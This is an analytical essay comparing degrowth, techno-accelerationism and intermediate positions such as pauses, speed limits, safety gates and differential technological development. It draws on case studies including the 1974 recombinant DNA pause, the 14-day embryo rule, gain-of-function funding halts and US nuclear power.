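# Between degrowth and unrestricted acceleration: slowing technology compared with stopping it at a fixed point

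## What degrowth, unrestricted acceleration and the positions between them claim

Supporters of degrowth want rich countries to produce and consume less. Accelerationists want technology to advance as fast as inventors and markets can drive it, and think nearly every attempt to hold it back is harmful. The positions between them are more limited proposals to slow a technology down, to develop some technologies before others, to halt work for a while, or to give up a particular line of research for good.

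Stopping a technology at a chosen level limits how far it finally goes, whereas slowing it leaves that open. The two approaches may differ considerably in the dangers they avert and the benefits they sacrifice. They are hard to compare, partly because the camps want to limit different things. Some want a smaller economy and others want slower technology or less of it, but critics often treat these as the same goal.

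### Degrowth

The French word *décroissance* dates from the early 2000s, and the idea builds on critiques of economic growth from the 1970s, as the Lausanne economist Timothée Parrique recounts in *A response to the Financial Times*. Its supporters still have no agreed definition. In *Defining degrowth*, Parrique (2025) reviewed 115 definitions in English and French and proposed his own five-part definition: a downscaling of production and consumption, planned democratically by citizens, to reduce ecological footprints while sharing the burdens equitably and keeping people's wellbeing secure. The downscaling separates degrowth from green growth and sustainable development, whose supporters either expect output to keep rising or leave the matter open. Parrique accepts that GDP, the market value of everything an economy produces, would fall.

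Under degrowth, the economy shrinks until it is below some threshold and then levels off. Parrique prefers the word "downscaling" because it implies this return below a threshold. He borrows the image of the Plimsoll line, the mark on a ship's hull that shows how deep the ship may safely sit, from the ecological economist Herman Daly. Estimates of how much economies would have to shrink vary widely. Parrique (2025) collects several in *Réponse à Serge Latouche*, including 22 per cent for Germany by 2033, 50 and 65 per cent for France, and 1 to 2 per cent a year for countries of the European Union, the last from a study he co-wrote. The researchers used different methods, so the spread is not strictly a margin of error.

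All of this depends on a claim about decoupling, which means raising output while resource use and pollution fall. If rich countries could decouple fast enough, they would have no ecological reason to shrink their economies. The economist Daniel Susskind thinks that taxes, subsidies and regulation could redirect technical progress enough to achieve this, and that the last fifty years are a poor guide to what is possible. Parrique, in *A response to Daniel Susskind*, answers that this confuses whether growth can go on for thousands of years with whether countries can get back within ecological limits by 2050. He writes that no country has yet cut its total footprint while its economy grew. His example is aviation. Airlines keep a plane for 20 to 25 years, and no engineer expects a carbon-free airliner to replace today's fleets before 2030, so lowering emissions by then requires flying less.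 The example works well for a near deadline but gets weaker for later ones, which is why much of the disagreement is about timing.

Technology appears nowhere in Parrique's five parts. Jason Hickel, a professor at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, writes in his 2023 article *On Technology and Degrowth* that degrowth scholarship "embraces technological change and efficiency improvements", provided that these are feasible on the evidence, ecologically coherent and socially just. Growth is a rise in aggregate production at market prices, which is not the same thing as innovation. A society that wants better batteries or cleaner steel can pay for them directly, without expanding the beef, plastics and advertising industries in the hope of getting them indirectly. Shrinking the advertising industry would even free engineers to work on them.

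Hickel objects to relying on technology alone. Efficiency gains in a growing economy tend to go into more production, and some green growth scenarios depend on energy crops that might need land up to three times the area of India. In the Eurogreen model, the modellers he cites therefore first add efficiency measures, electrification and innovation to a business-as-usual baseline, then add cuts in less necessary production, a shorter working week, a job guarantee and wealth taxes. Hickel is persuasive that growth and innovation are different things, but less so that a shrinking economy could fund as much innovation as it needs, since he gives no estimate of how much it would produce.

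Some in the movement have been less friendly to invention. Latouche's *Farewell to Growth* sets out a sort of election programme for degrowth, which includes the point "Declare a moratorium on technoscientific innovation". Wilbert, in *Decolonizing the degrowth movements*, uses the contrast between this line and Hickel's as evidence that degrowthers have largely abandoned their critical attitude to technology.

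Both quotations are accurate, but Latouche's sentence goes on. After the moratorium he wants a serious assessment, and then research with new aims: green chemistry instead of toxic molecules, environmental medicine instead of an exclusive focus on genetics, and agro-biology instead of genetically modified crops. He would extend the moratorium to motorways, high-speed trains, incinerators and the ITER fusion project. In a footnote he quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who wanted knowledge to expand freely but with *phronesis* (practical wisdom). Latouche therefore did not propose to freeze technology permanently, though he did propose a fixed level of output, roughly that of 1960–70.

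Latouche and Hickel still disagree about the default. Latouche would stop innovation until someone has assessed it, while Hickel would let it continue wherever it passes his three conditions. Zoellick and Bisht (2018), in *It's not (all) about efficiency*, take a position between the two and offer criteria for sorting technologies, which should reduce ecological impact, increase people's autonomy and conviviality, and be open to all on equal terms. Latouche gives no such criteria and does not say who would carry out the assessment. Parrique, who still counts himself a follower, complains that the whole programme mixes goals with instruments, and compares such lists to a recipe that reads "vegetables, good taste, salt, hot, pasta, juicy". The complaint seems fair, since Latouche does not specify how long his moratorium would last.

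### Unrestricted acceleration

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote the best-known statement of the opposite view, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He describes accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He argues that growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology. Because populations in developed countries are falling and resource use has limits, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2 per cent of its value, with the rest going to everyone else.

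Andreessen accepts the discipline of competition and opposes monopolies and cartels, but he rejects restraints that regulators impose in advance. His main target is the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should not do something that might be harmful until they have shown it to be safe. He blames the principle for the failure to build more nuclear power plants.

From this Andreessen draws his most quoted claim, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He argues that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and he calls preventing such an AI from existing "a form of murder". The arithmetic is sound if other things are equal, since each year of delay loses the lives the technology would have saved that year. But it leaves out anyone the technology itself might kill, and he gives no figure for either the lives saved or the lives lost.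 He lists "existential risk", along with "sustainability" and "de-growth", among the names of what he describes as a long campaign to demoralize society, and so avoids weighing that risk against the benefits.

Andreessen also misdescribes his opponents when he presents degrowth as a wish for fewer people, less energy and more suffering. Hickel does want rich countries to use less energy, but Parrique's definition of degrowth includes wellbeing and doesn't call for a smaller population. A reviewer in 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* similarly complained that Andreessen was fighting a strawman, since most reasonable people like technology well enough.

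The effective accelerationism movement, or e/acc, is older than the manifesto. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, introduced it in May 2022, and Andreessen later put that account at the top of his list of "patron saints". The founders' *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from physics and has little to do with saving lives. It claims that matter tends to arrange itself so as to capture free energy and turn it into entropy, that the universe favours arrangements that do this better, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are products of that tendency. The founders also argue against trying to control the process. Markets contain many competing experiments, they say, and by a theorem of the geneticist Ronald Fisher the average fitness of a population rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. In their view, regulators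 reduce this variety and work from crude models of a system too chaotic to steer. The founders conclude that people should let the process run and speed it up where they can, and that keeping civilization in a "static equilibrium" would forfeit huge benefits and end in catastrophe.

The physics does not support the advice, because an outcome the universe favours is not necessarily good. Doctors spend their careers fighting such outcomes. The evolutionary argument is better, and it is a fair warning against freezing everything. But selection improves a population only when failures stay small enough for other variants to survive, so the argument does not apply to an experiment that might destroy all the variants at once. Someone who wants to hold back one such experiment and leave the rest of the economy free to compete is not asking for a static equilibrium.

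### The positions in between

Some of the middle positions are about the economy. Parrique reserves "degrowth" for the transition and uses "post-growth" for the destination, a steady economy in harmony with nature where people share wealth fairly and prosper without growth. Agrowth is indifference to growth. The environmental economist Jeroen van den Bergh has argued for it, and wants governments to pursue environmental and social aims directly and ignore GDP, whether it rises or falls. Supporters of agrowth do not need to settle the dispute about decoupling in advance.

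The other positions are about technology. Selective relinquishment means permanently giving up a line of research that seems too dangerous while continuing others. Supporters of differential technological development would delay technologies that raise risk and speed up those that lower it, so that, for example, a vaccine platform comes before the means to engineer new pathogens.

Pacing means controlling how fast a technology advances while leaving open how far it finally goes. Someone who favours it hopes that safeguards will catch up, and may expect the technology to end up where an accelerationist does, only later. A temporary pause stops development completely until a set date or until developers meet a condition. Its supporters may think only that the next step is premature, and need not think that the technology is bad or generally advancing too fast.

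| Position | Size of the economy | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Degrowth (Hickel) | Shrinks in rich countries, then levels off | Continues if feasible, ecologically coherent and just |
| Degrowth (Latouche) | Returns to about the level of 1960–70 | Halts for an assessment, then resumes with new aims |
| Post-growth | Steady | No single rule |
| Agrowth | No target | No general limit |
| Selective relinquishment | No target | One dangerous line ends for good |
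| Differential technological development | No target | Protective technologies come first |
| Pacing | No target | Speed has a limit, the final level does not |
| Temporary pause | No target | One field halts for a time |
| Unrestricted acceleration | As large as possible | As fast as possible |

### Growth and technology as separate axes

Views on economic growth and views on restricting particular technologies vary independently. Hickel wants less output and more of certain technologies. It is also possible to want fast economic growth and a ban on a single weapon or pathogen experiment, and most governments probably hold a view like this.

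If Andreessen is right that technology is the only lasting source of growth, an economy that gave up all technical progress would eventually stop growing. Holding back one technology would not necessarily stop growth, because the others would keep improving and existing inventions take years to spread. The effect on growth depends on which technology is held back. AI may speed up research in many other fields, so slowing it could reduce growth far more than slowing work on one chemical would.

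Supporters of degrowth and supporters of a pause in AI development both ask people to give up gains now to avoid a disaster later. Both face the same two objections, that growth or AI development does good and that nobody could stop it anyway. Anyone who finds these objections too hasty when the subject is AI has some reason to examine them before using them against degrowth. Supporters of degrowth can add that ecological collapse might count as an existential catastrophe even if many people survived it, because the term covers the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved as well as human extinction.

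The arguments for degrowth and for an AI pause are similar in form, but their premises have little in common, so a person can accept either, both or neither without contradiction. The case for degrowth depends on whether rich economies can cut their environmental footprints fast enough while they grow. The case for an AI pause depends on whether developers can control the systems they are about to build, and whether a halt would help them learn how. The obstacles also differ. Degrowth would affect nearly every industry and household in a rich country and leave its economy permanently smaller. A pause would restrict the most advanced work of a few companies, but rival states would have to be able to check that none of them was cheating.

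Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, distinguished his position from degrowth in July 2026. His research group, the AI Futures Project, had just published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, until 2040. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor, adding that anyone who wants the benefits of growth has to avoid the risks. Rodriguez and Cox, in an introduction to the plan, describe a slowdown with "economic growth roughly doubling every year". The world economy has never grown nearly that fast. Because the figure belongs to a scenario, it is good evidence of what the group wants but not of what a delay would do. Semafor's columnist went further and argued that, given enough data centres, present AI systems could feed years of growth even if frontier development stopped at once.

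Commentators disagreed about what kind of restriction the plan contains, though one plan can contain a delay, a pause and a ban. Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as slowing a technology whose arrival people cannot prevent. Semafor's columnist described a temporary pause of a couple of years. Rodriguez and Cox described a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve AI faster than people can follow. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thought that an Axios reporter's summary, "slow everything down", was not technically wrong but easy to misread, since vast economic growth would come before superintelligence.

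## How slowing, pausing and stopping differ

Commentators could describe Plan A as a slowdown, a pause and a ban partly because those words have no agreed meanings. Let A(t) be the level a technology has reached at time t, and L(t) the highest level the rules allow at that time. Developers who obey the rules keep A(t) at or below L(t). Most proposals to hold a technology back are instructions for how L(t) should change over time.

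The level can be any quantity that tracks what matters about the technology, such as the number of days a laboratory can keep an embryo alive. Many technologies have no single good measure, and for those, people will argue about A before they discuss L.

### The options defined

A fixed cut-off sets L(t) = c at every date. The level c may be the technology's current level or far above it. If it is far above, developers carry on as before until they reach it.

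A pause keeps L constant for a time. In the simplest version, L stays at its present level for D years and then the rule lapses. If the pause ends when a condition is met rather than on a set date, nobody knows D in advance.

A speed limit raises the cap L over time, for instance L(t) = L(0) + vt, where v is the permitted advance per year. The MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, give a formal version in which a regulator sets a cap for each date, none lower than the one before. A firm faces no penalty at or below the current cap and an infinite penalty above it, so a firm that has fallen behind may catch up in a single jump. A stricter rule would limit the advance itself, so that a firm that stood still for three years would lose its allowance for those years. That rule is better if sudden jumps are the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo call their limit adaptive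 because the regulator can set later caps based on what it has learned about the technology by then.

A safety gate keeps L at one level until developers pass a stated test, then raises it to the next level, which may have its own gate. A pause that ends when developers pass a safety test is hard to distinguish from a gate at the present level. The main difference is that a pause happens once and the limit then goes away, while a gate can be one of a series.

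An input limit restricts the money, materials or staff that go into the work. This usually lowers the pace of A but sets no L, so developers may go as far as those inputs take them. Sometimes an input limit creates a ceiling by accident. If the next step needs a single experiment that costs more than the whole permitted budget, developers cannot take that step until the experiment gets cheaper.

Suppose that a technology stands at level 100 and would advance by 10 levels a year if everyone left it alone.

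| Rule | Level after 10 years | Level after 50 years | Year in which it reaches level 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 600 | 50 |
| Five-year pause, starting now | 150 | 550 | 55 |
| Speed limit of 5 levels a year | 150 | 350 | 100 |
| Safety gate at 120, passed in year 8 | 140 | 540 | 56 |
| Safety gate at 120, never passed | 120 | 120 | Never |
| Fixed cut-off at 120 | 120 | 120 | Never |

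An input limit would give the same figures as the speed limit if it halved the pace, but nobody could guarantee that it would. The figures assume that work resumes at its old pace after a halt. If unused resources build up during the halt (an overhang), the technology will then advance faster and make up some of the delay.

### The argument that they differ only in degree

Slowing a technology enough looks like stopping it. If the speed limit in the example were 0.1 levels a year instead of 5, the technology would stand at 108 after eighty years and take two centuries to reach 120. The cut-off at 120 lets developers reach that level in two years. For anyone alive today, the very slow speed limit is the stricter rule, so it seems odd to treat the difference between "slowing" with a speed limit and "stopping" at a cut-off as fundamental.

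On average, a short stop also amounts to a slowdown. The five-year pause and the half-speed limit both reach level 150 after ten years. If a government repeated the pause every decade, the two paths would meet every ten years. If it instead alternated one-month pauses with one month of full-speed development, hardly anyone would notice a difference from the half-speed limit.

Every speed limit is a series of caps. On any given day L is a single number, and a developer who wants to exceed it faces the same prohibition as under a cut-off at that number. Koh and Sanguanmoo's definition requires only that the caps never go down, so a series of equal caps satisfies it. A fixed cut-off is therefore a speed limit with a speed of zero, on the same scale as 0.1 and 5.

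Each of these arguments compares the rules over a fixed period (a lifetime, a decade or a day) and is correct for that period. In practice, this means an inspector cannot tell from today's limit alone which kind of rule is in force. The differences appear when the rules are compared over an unlimited period.

### Three questions that separate them

Under a speed limit of v levels a year, a technology starting at level 100 reaches a later level x after (x − 100)/v years. That may be an extremely long time, but it is finite for every v above zero. If v is zero, the technology never reaches level x.

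In the long run, slowing a technology differs from stopping it at a fixed point only if the limit L eventually passes every level. If L starts at 100 and a regulator raises it by 10 levels in the first year, 5 in the second, 2.5 in the third, and so on, L will rise every year but never reach 120. In any given year this rule looks like a speed limit, but it keeps the technology below a fixed level, just as a cut-off does.

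The three policies differ in whether the loss they cause is bounded. In the example, the pause makes every later level exactly five years late, while under the cut-off no level above 120 ever arrives. The speed limit falls between them because the delay grows with the level. Level 200 arrives ten years late and level 600 fifty years late. Unless there is a highest level worth having, this delay grows without end, although each level still arrives. People who treat slowing and pausing as roughly the same policy overlook that, over a long enough period, a permanent speed limit causes a far greater loss than a pause that looks equally strict at the start.

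The rules differ in who or what can raise the limit, L. Under a speed limit or a pause with an end date, L rises on schedule without anyone having to act. Under a cut-off, L stays fixed until a legislature repeals the rule, so "for ever" means only that the rule itself has no provision for raising L. A gate needs a test, somebody to run it and somebody to accept the result. If any of these is missing, the gate works as a cut-off, which is why two rows of the table are identical. Nobody can know when a gate becomes law whether it will work as a cut-off.

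Koh and Sanguanmoo add another reason why slowing and stopping are not symmetrical. Developers in their model cannot undo an advance, so slowing now keeps open the option of stopping later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. After a stop at a fixed limit, development can continue only if somebody has the power to raise the limit and would use it.

The argument that slowing and stopping differ only in degree is right about their effects over a short period, which is what matters to many people. As rules, though, they differ in kind, because they differ in what happens to L when nobody intervenes. Proposals are often vague about this, but limits that governments and scientists have imposed are easier to examine.

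### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Their usual host for the combined DNA was *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, while other work continued. The first gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

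In their letter, Berg's group asked scientists to wait until they had a better estimate of the hazards or had found ways to keep the new molecules from spreading. The group also assigned responsibility for this condition by asking the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting the following year.

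That meeting took place at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Participants recommended that most of the experiments go ahead under containment that matched their estimated risk. NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment, a requirement to use weakened bacteria for riskier work, and a short list of forbidden experiments. The guidelines thus replaced the pause with a set of gates and a few cut-offs. From 1978 NIH relaxed the guidelines as the feared hazards failed to appear, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions. US regulators approved human insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982.

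This is about as clear an example of a temporary halt as there is in history. It delayed most of the affected work by roughly two years, and the field then went on to the later levels. But the people who wanted to do the experiments had set the condition and largely judged whether they had met it. They also settled for containment before they had good evidence about the danger. NIH scientists tested the worst fear directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria, but they didn't publish their results until 1979.

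### The 14-day rule for human embryos, 1984 to the present

Here A is the number of days researchers can keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory, and L has been 14 for more than thirty years.

The British government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The Department of Health & Social Security published the committee's conclusions in July 1984 as the *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology*. The committee recommended allowing research on an IVF embryo, "whatever its provenance", up to the fourteenth day, according to a passage that a peer read to the House of Lords that October, recorded in Hansard's *Human Fertilisation Warnock Report*. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 then made it a crime to keep an embryo alive in the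 laboratory any longer, as Warnock later recalled. Researchers must stop earlier if the primitive streak, the band of cells that marks the start of a single body, appears before then.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) gives two biological reasons for the choice: an embryo of that age cannot feel pain, and it only becomes one definite individual around then. The committee wanted a compromise that let some research proceed, and did not think that an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) also quotes Warnock's administrative reason for choosing a number: "everyone can count up to 14", and everyone can keep and examine records. This is an advantage of a cut-off over a gate, because an inspector only has to check dates.

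When Parliament passed the 14-day rule (L = 14), nobody could keep an embryo alive in culture for more than five or six days (A ≈ 6), so the rule restricted no one for a quarter of a century. In 2016, teams at Cambridge and Rockefeller University reported growing embryos to 14 days and then destroying them. Since then, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics points out, the law rather than technique has determined when experiments end. When a cut-off is set well above the present level, the people who agree to it give up little, and the burden falls later on researchers and patients who had no part in the agreement.

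The 14-day rule sets no condition for lifting it. Pressure to change it grew soon after A caught up with L. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped the limit from its guidance. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021), the society did not set a new time limit. It recommended several phases of review for each longer study, with the reviewers deciding when the study must stop. This changed the cut-off into a gate, but only in guidance, which cannot override a statute.

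The British regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), recommended in 2024 that Parliament extend the limit. Under its plan, researchers could apply case by case to go beyond 14 days, up to a maximum of 28, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The plan puts a gate at 14 days and a cut-off at 28, so L would stay at 14 except for projects that pass review. Parliament would also have to change the clause about the primitive streak, which would otherwise still end experiments at about the same point as now.

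The proposed limit is 28 days because from about that day researchers can study tissue that women donate after a miscarriage or a termination. The proposal would let them study the two weeks before then, for which they have neither cultured embryos nor donated tissue. Supporters hope to learn about miscarriage and defects of the heart and spine. Opponents reply that work on embryos between 7 and 14 days old has barely begun, and that an embryo in a dish may develop too differently from one in the womb for the extra two weeks to be of much use. The Nuffield Council concluded in 2017 that there were no significant grounds for expecting rapid progress from longer culture, though it grants that the scientific case may have changed since.

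Legislators have not acted to change the limit. In July 2025 a health minister told the Lords that her department had no current plans to extend it, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025). The Nuffield Council on Bioethics planned to publish the final report of its own review in autumn 2026, and its *Public dialogue* presents three possible futures for the rule for people to consider.

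In November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted by 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, which Dutch law had forbidden. Until then they could use only embryos left over from IVF, which are already too developed to show what happens in the first hours after fertilisation. The new law still keeps the 14-day maximum, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). The Dutch Health Council had recommended raising it to 28 days, as the Progress Educational Trust's *Health Council of the Netherlands recommends doubling the 14-day limit* reported.

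The rule's long life, which its admirers often cite, is mostly weak evidence that it works, because nobody could have broken it in its first 25 years. It has had a real test in the ten years since 2016, and the limit has survived in both countries. Unusual conditions helped, since few laboratories do this work, the unit is easy to count, and many citizens object to the research on moral grounds. Scientists have also found a way around part of the rule by building embryo-like structures from stem cells, which British embryo law doesn't clearly cover.

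### The pause on gain-of-function funding, 2014 to 2017, and the 2025 order

The kind of gain-of-function research that alarmed people involves altering a pathogen so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. In 2011 two teams showed that they could make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, but it lasted a year.

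The longer halt began on 17 October 2014, after a summer of accidents with anthrax, flu and smallpox at US government laboratories. The White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals by the respiratory route, and asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The halt was to end when the government adopted a new federal policy after public deliberation. NIH halted 21 projects at first and later exempted ten of them.

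On 19 December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework under which a panel reviews proposals for such work before the department funds them, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. Review of individual proposals had replaced the pause, though only a handful of projects went through the panel in the following years. In 2024 the government wrote a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order that suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had replaced that policy, and gave them 120 days to do so. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

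Each halt's release condition was a document that the government itself had to write, so researchers could do nothing to meet it, however safe they made their laboratories. That made it worse designed than Berg's condition, which scientists could work towards. For the field as a whole, both halts were also closer to an input limit than to a cap, because they restricted federal money. A laboratory with foreign or private funds could carry on, although the 2025 order also required officials to draw up a plan for research without federal funding.

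### Nuclear power in the United States

No federal law ever capped the number of American reactors. Utilities ordered many until about 1974, then cancelled more than a hundred, including every one they had ordered after that year. They placed no new orders for about three decades after 1978.

Reactors came to take longer and cost more to build. A court decision in 1971 required regulators to carry out full environmental reviews. Safety requirements grew through the decade, and again after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, often while plants were half built. Opponents also challenged licences. Plants that opened around 1970 had taken about six years to build, while many that opened in the late 1980s took well over ten and cost several times as much after inflation.

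There was no formal limit on building reactors, so there was no set condition for lifting one. Construction revived a little when Congress offered subsidies and loan guarantees in 2005. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than double the original cost estimate. In May 2025 the president ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Although construction of new reactors had nearly stopped, the older ones kept running and supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity.

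### How a slowdown becomes a de facto ban

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. In response, Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) points to nuclear technology. Nielsen thinks it plausible that opposition stopped or considerably delayed some types of it. Opponents raised the cost of development until nobody went ahead, although no legislature had banned these types. Many possible designs remained unexplored.

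Interest on borrowed money can cause this. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a dollar that a utility borrows at the start of a five-year project has become a debt of $1.61 by the time the plant opens. If the project takes twelve years, the debt is $3.14. A delay that seems only to slow the work therefore also raises the price of the product. Once that price is higher than customers will pay, the next project doesn't go ahead, and the pace of A drops to zero although nobody has set an L.

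Nielsen anticipates the objection that a technology which costs that much has no large commercial potential, so Bostrom's claim still holds. He answers that commercial potential isn't fixed, because public sentiment, among other things, can change it drastically. France built most of its reactors in the same years and came to get most of its electricity from them, which partly supports his answer. But opposition was only one cause of the American decline. Growth in electricity demand fell sharply after the 1973 oil shock and interest rates were very high around 1980, so utilities would have cancelled many orders anyway. How much of the stop was due to deliberate resistance is still disputed.

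Gates can close in the same unplanned way. Kheriaty recounts an American example in *On Embryo-Destructive Research*. He opposes the research, but the sequence of events does not depend on his view of it. In the late 1970s, federal rules required an Ethics Advisory Board to approve any federally funded research on IVF embryos. The board endorsed such research in principle in 1979, but its charter expired before it had approved any proposals. The government neither revived the board nor repealed the requirement, so it could not fund this research until Congress removed the rule in 1993.

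In 1976, California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to permanently dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, and the condition remains unmet. In Australia, according to the Nuffield Council, a legal interpretation that treats stem-cell models as embryos has effectively halted research on the models.

A de facto ban of this sort is easier to undo than a statute in one way, since work can resume as soon as somebody finds a cheaper method or appoints a new board. It is harder to undo in another way, because no one announced it. No one has the duty of reviewing it, and a legislature that never voted for a stop may not realise that there is one. People who only want to slow a technology can find themselves allied with people who want to end it, and the two groups may ask for the same permits and reviews. A deadline for the reviewers,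 like the 18 months in the 2025 nuclear order, guards against the drift into a ban, but it also puts pressure on them to approve designs they have not finished checking.

### What four cases can and cannot show

Four examples are enough to refute a few sweeping claims. A pause is not always a ban, since scientists can halt promising work and resume it within a couple of years. A fixed limit can hold for a decade even when researchers are able to cross it and want to. A country can also nearly stop building something without ever prohibiting it.

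These cases are much weaker evidence of how often such things happen, because they are famous, and pauses that scientists proposed and everyone ignored have left less of a record. The commercial stakes also varied. Reactors were a large industry, but hardly anyone profits from growing embryos for a third week or making flu more transmissible, so those two limits met less resistance than a limit on a lucrative technology would.

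It is also unclear from these cases how much harm the limits prevented. Recombinant bacteria caused no epidemic, but later experience suggests that they would not have caused one without the pause either. The limits on gain-of-function research may have prevented laboratory accidents, but nobody can count accidents that didn't happen. Limiting nuclear power may have prevented some harm, but it also caused some, because American utilities burned coal in place of some of the reactors they cancelled, and air pollution from coal kills people.

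The largest gap in these precedents is that none of the four authorities set a true speed limit, meaning a cap that rises on a schedule. They used halts, reviews and fixed numerical limits, or relied on costs to limit the technology. Models such as Koh and Sanguanmoo's can be used to argue for a speed limit, but these precedents don't directly support one.

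## Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The pause in recombinant DNA experiments that Paul Berg's group requested in 1974 was short, but it gave scientists time to agree on safeguards before the experiments resumed.

Differential technological development is a general strategy of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Its supporters care about the order in which technologies arrive, so they can favor it whether they want technology as a whole to speed up, slow down or continue at its present pace.

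Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in year 20 and protection against it in year 30, with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year between. The chance of getting through all ten years is 0.98 to the power of ten, or about 82 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe before protection arrives is about 18 per cent. There are several ways to close the gap between the two arrivals.

| Change | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Unprotected years |
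|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 |
| Hurry the protection | Year 20 | Year 20 | 0 |
| Delay the danger | Year 30 | Year 30 | 0 |
| Move researchers from one to the other | Year 25 | Year 25 | 0 |

Developing the protective technology sooner speeds up technology overall, delaying the dangerous one slows it down, and moving researchers between them leaves the average arrival date unchanged. In every row, both technologies exist by year 30.

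*Differential technological development*, an introduction written for the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano on why the order of development matters more than its speed in the long run. He argues that replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would make the next century much more pleasant, but that afterwards the same things would happen a hundred years sooner. This is nearly right, but the timing of asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions doesn't depend on technological progress, so a civilization that develops everything sooner also has its defences against them sooner.

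### From leaky bans to the vulnerable world

The idea is much older than its name. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces it to the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of siege defence among threatened cities to make aggressive war impractical.

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in 2002 in *Existential Risks*. He argued that an imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology is a tiny robot that copies itself in the wild. Since nobody could enforce such a ban perfectly, he proposed influencing the rate and sequence of development instead. He wanted defences against these robots to be in place before many countries could build the robots, and vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear to come before new biological weapons. Bostrom favoured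 slowing dangerous technologies but not technology as a whole, and he counted a permanent failure to develop it as an existential disaster in its own right.

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defended the strategy of changing the order in which technologies arrive against the charge that nobody can steer technology. By *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), his definition of the strategy singled out technologies that raise or lower existential risk, including risk from nature. The hypothesis, as the astronomer Ćirković restates it, is that technological development under conditions like today's will probably devastate civilization. Bostrom no longer thought a better order would be enough in such a world. He believed it would also need surveillance and enforcement on a scale no government has attempted.

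The argument has three premises. Some technologies raise total risk and others lower it. People can change when a technology arrives, even if they can't prevent it forever. Changing the arrival dates changes the total risk, as in the table. If all three are true, funders and governments can reduce risk without a permanent ban.

### The completion conjecture and the futility objection

Bostrom imagines a policymaker who wants to cut funding for a field because of what it might produce. Scientists object that the cut would be futile because somebody will eventually build any feasible technology. Their objection assumes what he calls the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research and development effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

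The conjecture is about capabilities, such as flying straight up, rather than particular machines. Sandberg points out that most possible machines will never be built, because the number of designs grows exponentially with the number of parts. As evidence for the conjecture, he offers Leonardo's flying screw, which preceded the helicopter by centuries, and Charles Babbage's calculating machine, conceived in the 1820s and mostly built by 1991. Such examples prove little, because people are less likely to remember ideas that were never realized.

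He has a better argument, based on what he and others call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that 50 laboratories could each develop something harmful, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it to be safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Protective projects benefit from the same effect, because only one funder has to recognize a good one. In practice funders tend to copy one another, so they are more likely to neglect a good project than if they judged independently.

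Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't specify when any technology will arrive. The futility objection works against differential technological development only if a technology will arrive at the same time whatever anyone does. Hardly any scientist believes this. Bostrom remarks that researchers almost never object to a funding increase on the grounds that someone abroad would do the work anyway.

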